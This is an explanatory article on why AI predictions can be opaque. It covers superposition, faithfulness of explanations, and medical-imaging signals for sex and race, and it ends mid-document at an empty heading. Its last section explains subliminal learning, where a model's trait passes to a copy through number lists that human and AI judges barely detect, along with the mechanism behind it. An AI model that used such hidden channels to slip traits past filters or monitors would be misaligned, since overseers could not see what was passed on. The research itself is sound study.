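# When people cannot see or explain how AI makes its predictions, and what AI-assisted analysis adds

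## Background: models, signals and explanations

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function that takes in data, such as a photograph or a set of medical records, and returns a prediction. Some models can predict things that human experts cannot tell from the same data, such as a person's sex from a photograph of the retina or a patient's self-reported race from a chest X-ray. Often nobody, including the model's builders, can say which pattern in the data contains the information or how the model uses the data to make its prediction. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how trained models work, try to find out, and they increasingly use other AI systems to do it.

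### How training produces a rule that nobody wrote

Most of these models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple fixed function. The weights are the network's parameters, and there can be millions or billions of them. Designers choose how many layers a network has and how they connect, but not the weights.

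Training sets a network's weights. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (Stein and Raidl, 2026) describes the usual procedure, supervised learning. Researchers collect examples with the right answers attached, such as pictures of animals labelled with the animals' names. They choose a loss function, which measures how far a prediction is from the right answer as a single number, often the squared difference. The weights start at random values. An algorithm, normally some version of gradient descent, calculates a small change to each weight that would reduce the loss, makes those changes, and repeats this many times. The researchers then try the network on a test set of examples not used in training. If it does poorly, they change the set-up and train again; otherwise they keep it. For a language model, the right answer is the next word of a text, and Quanta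 Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* puts the number of repetitions in the trillions.

People write and understand the loss function and the update step. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) points out that students in a first machine-learning class often have to program the update step themselves. But no one writes the rule that turns a picture into the word "cat"; the final weights determine that rule. In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, Kästner and Crook (2024) accordingly separate the architecture, which programmers specify, from the structure that emerges in training.

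Anyone who has the trained network can print every weight and record its activations, the lists of numbers that its internal layers compute for a given input. But even with all these numbers, a person can predict little about what the network will do with the next input without running it.

### A score that anyone can read

The qSOFA score, which doctors use at the bedside, estimates whether a patient with a suspected infection is at high risk of dying. According to *Comparative Prognostic Performance of qSOFA and SOFA in Emergency Department Patients*, the patient gets one point for breathing at least 22 times a minute, one for a systolic blood pressure of 100 or less, and one for an altered mental state. A score of 2 or more indicates high risk. Someone who breathes 24 times a minute, has a blood pressure of 95 and is fully alert scores 2, and a nurse can say exactly where each point came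 from. An image network's output can't be traced this way, because a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, and each passes through many layers of weights that have no names.

A readable score can still predict poorly. A standard measure of a classifier is its AUC, the chance that it scores a random positive case above a random negative one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. *qSOFA is a Poor Predictor of Short-Term Mortality in All Patients* covers 27 studies with 380,041 patients and reports a median AUC of 0.68 for predicting death in hospital, with individual studies ranging from 0.55 to 0.82.

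A model that people can understand can be as accurate as a black box. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives the example of COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, but a three-rule model that uses only age and the number of past crimes is equally accurate. Rudin thinks simple models usually do as well when the data are a table of meaningful variables. Her case is harder to make for images, because a single pixel means nothing by itself, and she grants that deep networks brought major gains there.

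### Three questions about a prediction

When people say that they do not understand a model's prediction, they may be asking any of three things:

- Which signal does the model use? A signal is a pattern in the data that carries information about what is to be predicted, whether or not a person can notice it.
- How does the model compute its prediction from that signal?
- Why does the signal exist in the world at all?

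Answering one of these questions can leave the others unanswered. The philosopher Emily Sullivan, in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, compares two image networks of roughly the same design, whose computations are equally hard to follow in detail. One classifies photographs of moles as melanoma or harmless. Doctors have extensive evidence connecting a mole's appearance with cancer, so they have a good idea why the signal is there. The other network used photographs from a dating site to guess whether a person identified as gay or straight. With five pictures per person, it reached an AUC of 0.91 for men and 0.83 for women. Its developers took this as support for a theory that hormones before birth shape both faces and sexual orientation. But they acknowledged that the network also picked up grooming habits and the conventions of dating-profile pictures, which have nothing to do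 with prenatal hormones.

Grooming is a confounder in this case, a factor that correlates with the target and that a model can use in place of the property of interest. Snow is another in pictures of wolves, but confounders can be much less visible than that. Sullivan also discusses "deep patient", a network that predicts diseases from medical records and did surprisingly badly on uncomplicated diabetes. Its makers suspected that doctors test for diabetes at so many routine check-ups that the frequency of testing is a poor guide to who has it. If they are right, the network's predictions for other diseases were partly based on doctors' decisions to order a test.

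Sullivan concludes that a lack of evidence linking a network to the world limits how well we can understand the world through it, much more than the network's opacity does. Beisbart, in *Digging deeper with deep learning?*, is more doubtful. He argues that a network's output can tell scientists why something happens only if the network contains an explanation, and that scientists typically do not know whether it does. He accepts that they can still use networks to infer relevant facts in a wider investigation. The melanoma case fits his view at least as well as hers, since most of the explanation comes from dermatology and the network suggests where to look.

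### The detection gap and the explanation gap

There is a detection gap when people cannot find, in the data, the signal that a model uses. There is an explanation gap when people cannot say how the model turns its input into its prediction, even with full access to the model. The retinal photographs show both gaps, but either can occur without the other.

A detection gap can exist without an explanation gap. Suppose a disease makes 5,000 of an image's 10,000 pixels slightly brighter and the other 5,000 slightly darker, in a fixed scattered arrangement, and that each shift is only 3% of the standard deviation of that pixel's ordinary random variation. A single pixel is then barely better than chance at detecting the disease, with an AUC of about 0.51. A model could instead add up the pixels that the disease brightens and subtract the rest. If the pixels vary independently, the random variation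 largely cancels while the small shifts accumulate, and the total has an AUC of about 0.98. Anyone can describe this model completely, because it is one long sum, but nobody can see the signal by looking at the image. The list of plus and minus signs does, in a sense, describe the signal, but a doctor who had that list still could not look at a new image and spot the disease.

The reverse case is more familiar. Kästner and Crook discuss CLIP, a network that learned to match images with the text that accompanied them on the internet. When researchers stuck a paper label with the word "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Everyone could see the label, so there was no detection gap, but seeing it did not explain why the network relied on the label rather than the fruit. Researchers came closer to an explanation when they examined the inside of the network and found neurons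 that respond to both images and text.

### Features, and how they overlap

Networks would be easier to explain if every neuron stood for one recognisable thing, but only some do. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) mentions neurons in vision models that respond to curves. Many others respond to mixtures of unrelated things, and neurons that stand for one thing seem to be rare in large language models. Researchers therefore look for features, which are properties of the input that a model represents internally, often as directions among its activations. Just as a list of two numbers is a point in a plane, a list of a thousand activations is a point in a space of a thousand dimensions. A feature is strongly present when that point lies far out along the feature's direction.

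People may not have a name for a feature. Elhage and colleagues considered defining features as properties that people can understand, but decided against it. If AlphaFold, the network that predicts how proteins fold, had discovered an important chemical structure, that structure would be a feature even if people did not understand it at first.

There is a further complication. A space has only as many directions at right angles to each other as it has dimensions. A layer can store more features than that if their directions overlap, and this is superposition. A case small enough to check by hand has three features in two dimensions. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work it through. Place three arrows of length 1 in a plane, at 120 degrees to each other. To store a set of features, add up the arrows of those that are active. To read a feature back,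 measure how far the resulting point lies along that feature's arrow. Because the cosine of 120 degrees is −0.5, each reading picks up −0.5 of every other active feature:

reading of feature 1 = f₁ − 0.5 f₂ − 0.5 f₃

where f₁, f₂ and f₃ are the true strengths. Networks commonly apply a function, the ReLU, that replaces negative numbers with zero. The table gives the readings when every active feature has strength 1.

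| Active features | Readings of 1, 2, 3 | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With one active feature, the ReLU removes the interference and the reading is exact. With two, both are read at half strength. With all three, the arrows cancel and the activation is identical to that of an input with no features, so no method of reading the activation can tell the two inputs apart.

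This trade-off works well if features are rare. When each of the three is active on 1% of inputs, independently of the others, two or more coincide on about 3 inputs in 10,000, and all three on one in a million. Elhage and colleagues found that small networks learn to make this trade-off in training. They trained networks to store five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were nearly always present, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite arrows, and at 90% it stored all five, as a pentagon. The team warned that it was very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks. Larger networks do have room for many features, because the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. *Math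 for AI safety* (2026) uses superposition to explain how a layer with thousands of dimensions could represent millions of concepts.

If an activation is a sum of overlapping features, researchers can try to separate them with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that rewrites activations as sums of a few features from a large learned dictionary. This relies on the hypothesis, stated in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), that dense activations are sparse combinations drawn from a much larger set of meaningful directions. Unlike in the plane with three arrows, nobody knows the directions in a trained network in advance, so the dictionary is an estimate that is difficult to check. Shi and colleagues report that SAEs whose directions had to stay close to their random starting values scored nearly as well on several common evaluations as fully trained SAEs.

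### What an explanation has to do

An explanation of a model should be true of the model, usable by its reader, and able to predict what the model does on new inputs.

Researchers use "faithfulness" to mean the degree to which an explanation describes what the model computes, as opposed to sounding plausible. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that people cannot judge faithfulness by reading an explanation, because anyone who could would already understand the model. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words whenever a model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions, because the highlights would help them tell right answers from wrong ones, but they would learn nothing about how the model works.

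An explanation's usefulness depends on what the reader can do after reading it. Beisbart's conditions for understanding include the ability to draw inferences from an explanation, and on one account he discusses, this includes inferences about cases that differ slightly from the original. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a direct test of this ability, in which people are given an input and the explanation, but not the model, and asked to predict the model's answer. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) compares an explanation to a model with a training set and a test set. It is easier for an explanation to fit the cases its author looked at than to fit new ones.

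These demands can conflict. Rudin observes that a completely faithful explanation would equal the original model, so if the model is too complicated for anyone to follow, the explanation is too. Any shorter explanation leaves something out and will be wrong somewhere. Rudin argues that people should not trust an explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time, because it is wrong the other 10%. Jacovi and Goldberg start from the same observation but propose degrees of faithfulness, so that an explanation can be good enough for a given task or range of inputs. Rudin's position is strong when three rules predict as well as the black box, but something like the graded standard seems hard to avoid when no readable model predicts as well as the network.

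A false explanation of a model can also predict its outputs well. Rudin describes models that predict re-arrest from age and criminal history, but not race. In her datasets, both factors correlate with race, so the rule "this person is predicted to be arrested because they are black" could reproduce most of the outputs even though the models don't use race. Showing that the rule is false would require cases that don't fit the correlation, and a random sample of new cases may contain few of them.

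Researchers can study a network's internals closely and still reach conflicting explanations of how it works. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite two teams who examined how the same model performs the same algorithmic task. Each team produced a mechanism that appeared valid, but the two mechanisms are inconsistent. Shi and colleagues therefore reserve the highest of their six levels of evidence for explanations that predict how the model's internal states and behaviour would change under conditions the explanation was not fitted to.

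## Medical images that reveal to AI what experts cannot see

The two best-documented detection gaps are the ones already mentioned, sex in retinal photographs and self-reported race in X-rays. Researchers have looked hard for the signal in both cases, but so far they have mostly just ruled out possible sources.

### Sex from photographs of the retina

Ophthalmologists have examined the retina, the light-sensitive tissue at the back of the eye, since the mid-1800s without learning to tell a man's from a woman's. *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning* (Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2017; journal version 2018) reports that a neural network can. A Google team looking for signs of heart disease trained the network on photographs from 284,335 patients, and it predicted sex with an AUC of 0.97 in two quite different groups of new patients.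 One group was 12,026 mostly white volunteers in the UK Biobank research study, and the other was 999 mostly Hispanic patients, most of them diabetic, from an American eye-screening service. Both sources had also supplied training images, so the study did not test the network on images from an unfamiliar hospital.

The network also predicted patients' ages from the photographs with an average error of 3.3 years, compared with about 7 years for guessing the mean age for everyone. Its predictions of body-mass index were barely better than guessing the mean.

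To find where the signal for sex might be, the team trained smaller networks to produce heatmaps. Ophthalmologists then described the maps without knowing what each network predicted. The maps for sex mostly highlighted the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. At best, a heatmap shows where the signal is, and these came from weaker networks than the one that scored 0.97.

In *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021), who were clinicians, repeated the task without writing code. They used a Google service that designs and trains a network automatically. With 173,819 photographs from UK Biobank, they got an AUC of 0.93 and an accuracy of 86.5%. Accuracy fell to 78.6% on 252 patients from Moorfields Eye Hospital in London, whose photographs came from a different camera.

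Most of that fall came from eyes with disease at the fovea, the small central pit that gives sharp vision. The network was right for 85.4% of the 144 eyes without such disease and 69.4% of the 108 eyes with it. Korot and colleagues took this as evidence that the fovea matters for the prediction. It may, but eyes with a damaged fovea can also differ from healthy eyes in other ways, and the network was trained on data from a largely healthy population. The network was also right for 77.0% of 714 photographs that the graders had rejected as too poor to assess.

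Some of the retinal differences between men and women can be measured by hand. Korot and colleagues cite a Japanese team that measured features such as the angles of blood vessels and predicted sex with an AUC of 0.78, although with only 111 images. Researchers have since found more differences and taught doctors to use them, but *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* still describes the features behind the networks' predictions as elusive.

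Later networks have not clearly improved on the 2017 score. Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*, list six results, and those from training sets of a few thousand images lie between 0.60 and 0.75. Their own best score was 0.75, on diabetic patients. They matched the men and women for age, ethnicity, blood sugar and severity of eye disease, so those factors cannot explain much of the score. They also cite evidence that ophthalmologists do no better than chance. The datasets and networks differ too much for a clean comparison, but the results are roughly what one would expect from a faint, scattered signal that a network needs many examples to learn.

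Like the retina, the cornea at the front of the eye contains such a signal. *Investigating the capability of deep learning models to predict age* reports an AUC of 0.88 for predicting sex from images of light rings reflected in the cornea.

### Race from X-rays and scans

Earlier studies had found that diagnostic models made different errors for different racial groups, even when given only the X-ray, although radiologists widely believed that nobody could tell a patient's race from one. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) therefore tested whether networks could detect race directly. They used patients' self-reported race and treated it as a social category rather than a genetic one.

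Researchers trained networks on chest X-rays from hospitals in Boston, Stanford and Atlanta to classify patients as Asian, Black or White. The AUC for each group was between 0.97 and 0.99 at the hospital that supplied the training images, and between 0.91 and 0.98 at the other two. Networks could also distinguish Black from White patients in chest CT scans (AUC 0.87 to 0.96), neck X-rays (about 0.91) and mammograms (0.81).

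The team then tried to rule out possible explanations, starting with patient characteristics that differ on average between racial groups and might show up in an image. If a network were only detecting body weight, for instance, a classifier given the patient's body-mass index should predict race about as well.

| What the classifier had | AUC for race |
|---|---|
| Body-mass index | 0.55 |
| Diagnoses | 0.52–0.61 |
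| Age, sex, diagnoses and body build together | 0.65 |
| The chest X-ray | above 0.95 |
| Breast density and age | 0.61 |
| The mammogram | 0.81 |

None of these facts predicts race nearly as well as the image does. Among patients of similar body-mass index, the networks still scored 0.92 to 0.99, and among patients whose X-rays showed no disease, they scored 0.91 to 0.95. Black patients have denser bones on average, so the team capped the brightness of the X-rays to remove that information. The AUC for Black patients stayed at about 0.95, though the team acknowledged that some bone may have remained visible. If the signal came from the accumulated effects of hardship on health, it should have been clearer in older patients, but it wasn't.

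One result fits less well: the AUC was only 0.75 when the team trained on data in which the groups had equal rates of each disease. Balancing a dataset usually means discarding images, which may account for some of the drop. Several weak cues can also add up to a strong one, as in the earlier example of 10,000 barely informative pixels. The combined test covers only recorded factors, and Gichoya and colleagues accepted that a mixture of these and other features could be partly responsible.

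### Looking for the signal in the image

The other tests altered the images. Any picture is a sum of coarse patterns, such as the outline of the chest, and fine ones, such as texture. A low-pass filter blurs the image by removing fine patterns, while a high-pass filter removes coarse ones. Networks trained on low-pass images predicted race well until the blurring was severe. Networks trained on high-pass images did well even when the radiologists on the team could not recognize the images as X-rays. So the signal is not confined to either the large shapes of the body or the fine texture.

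Shrinking the images gave a similar result. At 160 by 160 pixels the AUC was still above 0.95, and even at 4 by 4 pixels, which is 16 grey squares, it was better than chance.

Next the team divided each X-ray into a grid of nine patches, partly to check for the influence of the markers that hospital staff place near the edge. *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the same study, gives the figures for telling White patients from the others. Blacking out any one patch left the AUC at 0.90 or 0.91, so no single marker or organ was essential. The signal was spread widely but unevenly, since networks given only one patch scored 0.87 or 0.88 with a patch from the top row, about 0.81 with one from the middle row and 0.60 to 0.75 with one from the bottom.

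These experiments show that race information exists in many parts of the image. They are weaker evidence of which part the original network used, because the team trained a new network for each kind of filtered or cropped image, and each could learn whatever cue was left. Tests that altered only the images given to an already trained network are more informative about this, and performance fell further in them. Blurring reduced the AUC to between 0.64 and 0.72, and adding noise reduced it to between 0.74 and 0.80. Covering the regions that heatmaps had highlighted also lowered the AUC, but it stayed at 0.67 or higher, which suggests that those regions contained some of the signal but not all of it.

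Finally, networks trained on images from a single type of equipment or a single hospital location still predicted race well, which rules out a simple difference between machines or sites as the explanation. After these tests, Gichoya and colleagues reported that they "were unable to isolate specific image features" responsible for the predictions.

### What the taking of the image explains

Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023), in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, tested whether the signal for race might be in an X-ray's grey levels rather than its structure, by counting how many pixels had each intensity and ignoring where they were. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, report that these counts alone were enough to classify race. That would help to explain why tiny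 images and single patches are also enough. But grey levels depend on both the patient's body and how the image was exposed and processed, so the result doesn't show where the difference comes from.

According to Sutariya and Petersen, William Lotter's 2024 paper in *Nature Communications* identifies technical settings, such as the view (the direction of the X-ray beam), as major contributors to race recognition. Patients who can stand usually face the detector, so the beam enters through the back, while patients too ill to stand are often X-rayed from the front, in bed. If the mix of views differs between racial groups, a network can use the view as a clue to race.

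Lotter's finding counts against an assumption in the 2022 study, where Gichoya and colleagues presumed that two of their three hospitals imaged patients the same way regardless of race. Their tests could easily have missed such a difference. One machine can take several views, so controlling for the machine does not control for the view. The AI's success at other hospitals rules out a habit peculiar to one hospital, but if hospitals across the country tend to X-ray some groups in bed more often, the same clue would work in all of them.

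The 2021 version contains a more careful claim, that acquisition factors "alone are insufficient" to explain the performance. Lotter's finding is compatible with this claim, since a major contributor need not be the whole cause. Differences in viewing direction cannot explain why mammograms or neck X-rays from a single direction also reveal race.

In *RadDiff*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used AI to look for further clues. Their system describes small samples from two sets of X-rays, proposes differences between the sets, scores each proposal against all the images, and repeats. They gave it X-rays that a race classifier had confidently labelled White or Asian. It listed implanted catheters, breathing tubes and hernias for the White set, and mostly normal lungs for the Asian set.

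Shen and colleagues' conclusion that race prediction depends largely on non-biological confounders seems too strong. Their classifier was only about 75% accurate, and the system can propose only differences that it can put into words. Gichoya's team had already tried to predict race from diagnostic labels, including one for tubes and other devices, and reached an AUC of only 0.61. Devices may be one clue among many, but their presence alone cannot explain an AUC of 0.97.

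### Whether diagnostic models use the signal

A network trained to find disease can contain information about race without anyone intending it. Banerjee and colleagues trained one, froze its weights, and trained a new final layer that predicted race from its activations with an AUC between 0.80 and 0.86. This does not show that the diagnoses depended on race. Sutariya and Petersen describe work by Ben Glocker and colleagues, who found that race was about as easy to read from diagnostic networks as from a network trained on everyday photographs, so training on disease may add little information about race.

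Sutariya and Petersen tested whether simple preprocessing would reduce the racial information in such a network. Their starting AUC for race was only 0.64, but this isn't comparable with Banerjee's figure because they had already excluded side views, kept one image per patient and varied the training images at random. Cropping the X-rays to a box around the lungs did not change race prediction at the hospital that supplied the training data. At another hospital, it lowered the AUC for race from 0.62 to 0.59 and hardly changed the AUC for diagnosis (0.742 to 0.738). Blacking out everything beyond the lungs and a margin around them lowered the AUC for race further, to 0.57, but made diagnosis worse. Some of the racial information that carries over to a new hospital seems to come from outside the lungs, though the effect of cropping is small.

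There is some evidence that models use demographic information as a shortcut, treating this confounder as a sign of the disease. Trafton's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased* describes a 2024 MIT study of models that detect three chest conditions. The models that best predicted demographic traits also had the largest differences in diagnostic accuracy between groups. This is a correlation across models, so something else about a model could cause both.

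In *Shortcut or Overlap?*, Sharma (2026) intervened more directly, on age and sex rather than race. The activations of recent chest X-ray models predict sex with an AUC of 0.99. Sharma removed the directions for age and sex from the activations of six models and retrained a simple disease classifier on what remained. The AUC for disease fell in all 12 combinations of model and dataset, by up to 0.09.

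That could happen for two reasons. The classifier may have used age as a stand-in for disease, because the sick patients in the data were older. Or the disease and ageing may change the image in similar ways, as glaucoma and ageing both alter the optic disc, so that removing the signs of one removes some signs of the other. Sharma therefore repeated the test after pairing each sick patient with a healthy one of the same sex and nearly the same age. Age and sex no longer predict the disease among such pairs, so using them as a shortcut wouldn't help the classifier, but image features shared by ageing and the disease still would. The loss disappeared, to within the test's resolution of 0.005, which suggests that the classifier had used shortcuts. The result is less certain for the dataset with the largest loss, which allowed only 79 pairs, matched on age alone.

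### Oversight when people cannot see the signal

Hospitals often rely on a doctor to catch a model's mistakes. If a model relied on snow to recognise wolves, anyone looking at the pictures could notice. But Banerjee and colleagues imagine a model that uses race to misclassify every Black patient. A radiologist who sees only the same X-rays could not notice the pattern, because the radiologist cannot tell which patients are Black. The errors could do serious harm, because a patient whom a model wrongly declares healthy may get no treatment, as *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* points out.

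Removing information about race from the images is not a practical remedy either. By the time Gichoya's team had degraded the X-rays enough to hide race, the images were useless for diagnosis.

But people can measure a model's errors for each group of patients without knowing what signal it uses. In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) did this for 117 chest X-ray models. Each model gives an image a score and reports a finding if the score is above a threshold. If one group's scores are consistently higher, the model can rank patients within that group as well as in any other and still produce more false alarms for it.

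Lotfinia and colleagues found this pattern. At the Boston hospital, false alarm rates differed significantly by race in 107 of the 117 models. The median gap between the groups with the highest and lowest rates was 12 false alarms per 100 X-rays without the finding. At Stanford, 54 models showed a significant difference, with a median gap of 6. No model had a significant racial difference in AUC at either hospital, although the test would probably have missed differences below about 0.07. Among patients with the same X-ray view and age band, the false alarm gap remained significant in 88 models, down from 114, so view and age seem to explain only part of it.

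A hospital could reduce such a gap by changing the threshold for each group, without retraining the model or finding the signal. Lotter similarly narrowed a gap in missed diagnoses by setting a separate threshold for each view, which doesn't require knowing a patient's race. Hospitals would still have to check the result on their own patients. In the MIT study, retraining made the models fairer at the hospital that supplied the data, but large gaps reappeared for some models at other hospitals.

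## Why predictive patterns need not match human perception or concepts

Nobody has isolated the signals for sex and race in medical images, but their existence is not surprising. The training loss does not depend on whether people can see or name the patterns a network uses. People may be unable to see or explain a predictive pattern because it consists of too many weak cues, its details are too fine to notice, only one particular network can use it, or they have no concept that matches it.

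### Many weak cues

In the earlier example of 10,000 pixels, each shift was far too small to see, but together the shifts produced an AUC of 0.98. A short calculation shows why this happens and when it would not.

Suppose that a cue follows a bell curve in each of two groups, with the same spread in both, and that the two averages are d standard deviations apart. The AUC is the chance that a random member of the higher group scores above a random member of the other. The difference between two such scores also follows a bell curve. Its average is d and its standard deviation is √2, because the variances of the two scores add up. Therefore

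AUC = Φ(d/√2)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. A cue that separates the groups by 0.1 standard deviations has an AUC of Φ(0.07), or 0.53, which is barely better than guessing. To have an 80% chance of confirming at the usual 5% threshold that this cue exists at all, researchers would have to measure it in about 1,570 people from each group.

Adding up 1,000 such cues makes the gap between the group averages 1,000 times as large. If the cues vary independently within each group, the standard deviation of the total grows only by a factor of √1000, or about 32. The average totals are therefore d = 0.1 × √1000 = 3.16 standard deviations apart, and the AUC is Φ(2.24), or 0.99.

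Independence matters a great deal here. If every pair of cues has the same correlation r within each group, d shrinks by a factor of √(1 + 999r):

| Correlation between any two cues | AUC of the total |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 |
| 0.01 | 0.75 |
| 0.1 | 0.59 |

In the last case, the AUC stays at 0.59 however many cues are added. The cues share some of their variation, and summing them increases this shared variation as fast as it increases the signal.

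Correlation between cues can also improve prediction. Suppose half of the cues are higher in one group and the other half are lower. A model would then subtract one half from the other, which cancels the variation they share. With a correlation of 0.1, the AUC would be slightly higher than for independent cues. In an X-ray, for example, a longer exposure changes all the pixels together, which affects their sum much more than the difference between two sets of pixels. Training can find a suitable weighting without anyone knowing how the cues correlate.

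### Useful but fragile features

An adversarial example is an input, often a photograph, that someone has altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to make a network misclassify it. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that many of these errors, which researchers had tended to treat as aberrations, come from real signals in the data.

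They define "feature" more broadly than above, as any function f that assigns a number to an input x, whether or not a network represents it. They scale each feature to an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and write the correct label y as +1 or −1.

- A feature is useful if the average of y × f(x) is above zero, which means that the feature correlates with the correct label.
- A feature is robustly useful if that average stays above zero even when an adversary changes every input, within a set limit, in whatever way makes y × f(x) smallest.

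The total of 1,000 independent weak cues is useful but not robust. The average of y × f(x) for this total is 0.85. If an adversary can shift each cue by up to 0.1 standard deviations, the combined shifts can move an average member of one group to the average of the other, which lowers the figure to −0.85. A single strong cue with the same AUC would also start at 0.85, but the same limit would lower it only to 0.79. Spreading a signal over many cues therefore makes it harder to see and easier to reverse.

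To test whether networks learn from such features in real photographs, Ilyas and colleagues built training sets that look mislabelled. For example, they would alter a picture of a dog imperceptibly until an ordinary classifier's output was "cat", then label it "cat". They trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs. In one version, they chose each new label at random, so the visible content gave no useful information about it. In the other, they changed labels by a fixed rule, such as labelling every dog "cat", so a network that learned from the visible content would misclassify ordinary photographs.

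| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) | Accuracy on a restricted version of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Originals with correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, with random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, with new labels by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The new networks had used differences that people could not see to learn patterns that also hold in ordinary photographs. Different networks also seem to learn similar fragile features. When the team trained five network designs on the relabelled images, the designs that learned the most were also fooled most often by adversarial examples made for the original network.

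Later work has narrowed the claim. Ilyas and colleagues cite Gabriel Goh, who found that a little visible information leaks into the randomly labelled set, though it accounts for only a small amount of accuracy. They also cite Preetum Nakkiran, who made adversarial examples that do not exploit useful features and from which a new network cannot learn to classify. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots in one particular set of weights. The 2019 experiment therefore shows only that useful fragile features are one source of adversarial examples.

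*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful the fragile features are. If they were as useful as the natural content of images, networks should be able to learn good general-purpose representations from them alone. Ilyas and colleagues had run a narrower test, using classifiers both to extract the features and to evaluate them.

*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many fragile features respond to small parts of things that people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. Ilyas and colleagues concluded that as long as models rely on fragile features, no explanation can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model. But if many of these features respond to bits of noses and whiskers, an explanation could at least name what those bits belong to.

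### Signals specific to one model

Separately trained networks can detect sex in retinal photographs, so the signal is in the photographs and isn't specific to one network. By contrast, in subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues discovered in 2025, the signal is useful mostly to copies of the model that produced it.

In the experiment, researchers give one copy of a language model, the teacher, a standing instruction such as "You love owls" and ask it to continue short lists of numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything other than numbers in the requested format. They then fine-tune (further train) a second copy, the student, to produce the remaining continuations. The student never receives the instruction about owls. When the researchers ask for its favourite animal, it often names the owl, even though human readers and language models acting as judges find at most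 a slight trace of owls in the lists.

Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, fine-tuned a student model on 25,800 lists from a teacher model instructed to love cats. The student named the cat 87% of the time when fine-tuned with a rank-1 adapter, which can change each weight matrix in only one direction, and 3% of the time when fine-tuning could change all the weights freely.

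#### How unrelated outputs can pass on a trait

Cloud and colleagues gave a theorem for a simplified case, in which the teacher and the student start with identical weights and the teacher takes one small training step. To illustrate the idea, suppose the network has two weights, and learning to prefer owls changes the teacher's weights by (2, 1). Suppose also that the network's score for the number 654 happens to rise by 1 for each unit added to either weight. The teacher's score for 654 is now 3 higher than the student's. If the student learns to match that score, gradient descent raises both its weights equally, in the direction (3, 3). This change points in roughly the same direction as the teacher's, though the two are not identical.

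For larger networks, let J be the table of how strongly each output depends on each weight, and let Δ be the change in the teacher's weights. Learning to match the teacher's outputs moves the student's weights in the direction JᵀJΔ. The overlap of this movement with the teacher's change is

Δ · JᵀJΔ = |JΔ|²

which is a square and so never negative. The teacher's step lowered its loss on the owl task, so a small enough step by the student lowers that loss too, or at worst leaves it unchanged. This holds whatever outputs the student copies.

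Sharing the same starting weights matters because J is then the same for both networks. A student with different starting weights might have a score for 654 that falls as the first weight increases and rises as the second increases. Closing the same gap of 3 would move its weights in the direction (−3, 3), partly away from the teacher's change.

In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) extend the analysis to many training steps and find that part of the alignment persists. They test this on networks with ten outputs for handwritten digits and some additional "ghost" outputs that have no meaning. The teacher is trained only to classify digits, and its ghost outputs change only because they depend on the same hidden layers as the digit outputs. The student then learns to match those ghost outputs on images of random noise. Its training includes no digit images or labels,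 yet it classifies digits much better than chance.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, looked for the corresponding change in language models. They found that the instruction to love an animal acts on the teacher's activations approximately like adding a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector. The vector makes the model talk about the animal and slightly changes which numbers it produces, in a way that depends on the model. Fine-tuning on those numbers gives the student a similar vector. Removing the vector from the teacher while it wrote the numbers eliminated nearly all of the effect. The account also helps predict which traits will pass on, since across 16 animals, those whose vectors most changed the original model's stated preference tended to transfer best.

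Each training example gives a small but consistent push towards the vector, so this is another case of weak cues adding up. This would help explain why demonstrations usually need tens of thousands of examples, as *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) notes.

#### What later experiments changed

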